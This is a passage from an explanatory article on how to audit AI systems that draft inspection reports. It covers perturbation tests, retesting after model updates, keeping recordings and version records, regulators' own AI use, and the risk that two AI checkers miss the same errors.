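The researchers checked a random sample of the summaries by hand and judged most of the extracted details to be accurate, but they give no error rate. The paper also describes its original reports as synthetic in one place and real in another, so it is unclear how closely they resemble normal inspection reports.

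In a more demanding part of the study, the researchers reworded eight reports by hand without changing the main facts, making 16 reports in total. The model's answers on corrosion, cracking and moisture matched in every pair. Its risk scores matched exactly in 60% of comparisons and were within one point in 92%. This suggests the model's answers depended more on the facts than on the phrasing.

But a system that writes "satisfactory" for every building would pass both tests perfectly. To expose it, an auditor has to change one fact and leave the rest of the report alone, for example by replacing "no cracks in the east wall" with "a 3 mm crack in the east wall". The draft should then change only in that place. With a few hundred such pairs, the auditor could measure how often a system loses an abnormal finding.

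The study also had six AI models rate the consistency of the same sets of summaries on a scale of 1 to 100. Their average scores ranged from 81.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 93.5 for o3. An operator that switched AI judges between tests could mistake this difference for a change in the drafting system.

### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the version tested. A new language model can introduce errors, but so can less obvious changes such as a new speech recogniser, a revised prompt or an extra required box on the form. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one AI judge made its pass rate collapse.

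The old and new versions should process the same cases, because the cases on which they differ provide most of the information about which version is more accurate. Suppose the old version gets 15 of 299 abnormal cases wrong. The new version corrects 2 of these errors but gets 12 other cases wrong that the old one got right, so it makes 25 errors in total. The error rate rises from 5.0% to 8.4%. If each version had been tested on a different set of cases, that increase could look like chance.

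The increase in errors after the update is almost certainly not due to chance. If the update made no difference, each of the 14 changed results would be equally likely to be a new error or a corrected one, and 12 or more would be new errors only about 0.6% of the time. An engineer should also read the 12 new errors, since they may have a common cause, such as the updated system shortening entries about inaccessible points.

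The operator should keep using the old version until the new one passes. This isn't always possible with a model hosted by a vendor, because the vendor may change it without warning. A contract can require notice, and a small daily test can help detect unannounced changes. If a change makes the system omit 10% of defects, a test with 50 abnormal cases has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one omission.

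When a test finds a fault, someone has to deal with the records already filed, and nuclear plants have a good model for doing so. If a measuring instrument fails a calibration check, NRC inspectors look at whether the plant has listed the tests that relied on it, compared the instrument's error with each result, and assessed whether the affected equipment still works.

An operator could treat a faulty drafting system in the same way. It would list every record that the faulty version drafted, check the most safety-critical ones against their evidence, and repeat measurements where the evidence is missing or unclear. This requires each record to include the version number of the system that drafted it. Otherwise, a fault that affected two weeks of work could put several years of records in doubt.

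### What the operator has to keep

| Evidence | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Original recording, photographs and instrument files | Does the record match what the inspector said and measured? |
| Transcript and image descriptions | Did the error start before the drafting? |
| First draft and all later edits | Did the software or a person choose this wording? |
| Versions of the model, prompt and form | Which other records could have the same fault? |
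| Flags and the reviewer's response to each | Did anyone see a warning? |
| Access records and readings stored in tools | Was the inspector there, and did the number come from the gauge? |

The law sets minimum retention periods for many records, but auditors may need the evidence behind those records for longer. If an operator deletes recordings after 90 days, an annual audit can test only the last quarter of the year's work. For the pipe, the operator should keep the recording at least until someone has measured point A again and compared the two readings.

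Saving storage space is a poor reason to delete dictation recordings. Five minutes of compressed speech takes up about 1 MB, so 15,000 recordings of that length would fit on a cheap memory stick. Photographs and video take up much more space. Recordings can raise privacy concerns if they capture other people's conversations, so an operator might reasonably restrict who can play them.

Running the model again later can't replace the first draft, because the output may differ between runs and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version.

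### When auditors use language models too

Regulators have begun to use the same kind of technology as the companies they oversee. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, updated in January 2026, lists a text retrieval and generation tool called SimplifAI that staff already used in licensing, oversight and other work. Staff also had Microsoft Copilot for routine administrative tasks, while the agency was still testing ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini. The agency says AI doesn't replace professional judgement.

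The inspector general's office at the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations from its inspections, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026). Three months earlier, the office had published *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026), which examined how the department used such tools in patient care and documentation.

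The case for using AI in audits is strong. A person may have time to trace 299 records, but software could compare all 15,000 with their dictation and list the worst mismatches for the auditor. This could make it practical to look for rare errors in real records as well as in test sets.

The danger is that the operator's model and the auditor's model miss the same errors. Suppose drafts contain 100 errors and each model misses 20.

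| How the misses are related | Errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 4 |
| Partly related (correlation of 0.5) | 12 |
| Both miss exactly the same errors | 20 |

In the last case, the second check finds nothing new, yet the auditor may report that an independent review found no further problems. Even different AI systems are likely to miss some of the same problems. In Litvak's test, every AI reviewer missed the same seven omissions.

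An auditor can measure how often two checking systems miss the same errors by giving both the same test drafts and counting the errors that neither finds. If each system misses 20% of the errors and their misses are independent, both will miss about 4%. If the shared figure is much higher, the second system adds less protection than it seems to. Using a different model for the second system may help, but using a different method, such as starting from the recording instead of the record, is probably better.

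The auditor should also check part of the sample without any AI. If a model selects which records a person reads, that person will rarely see the errors the model can't detect. The auditor should draw this part at random before running any software, listen to the recordings, and send someone to measure some of the pipes.
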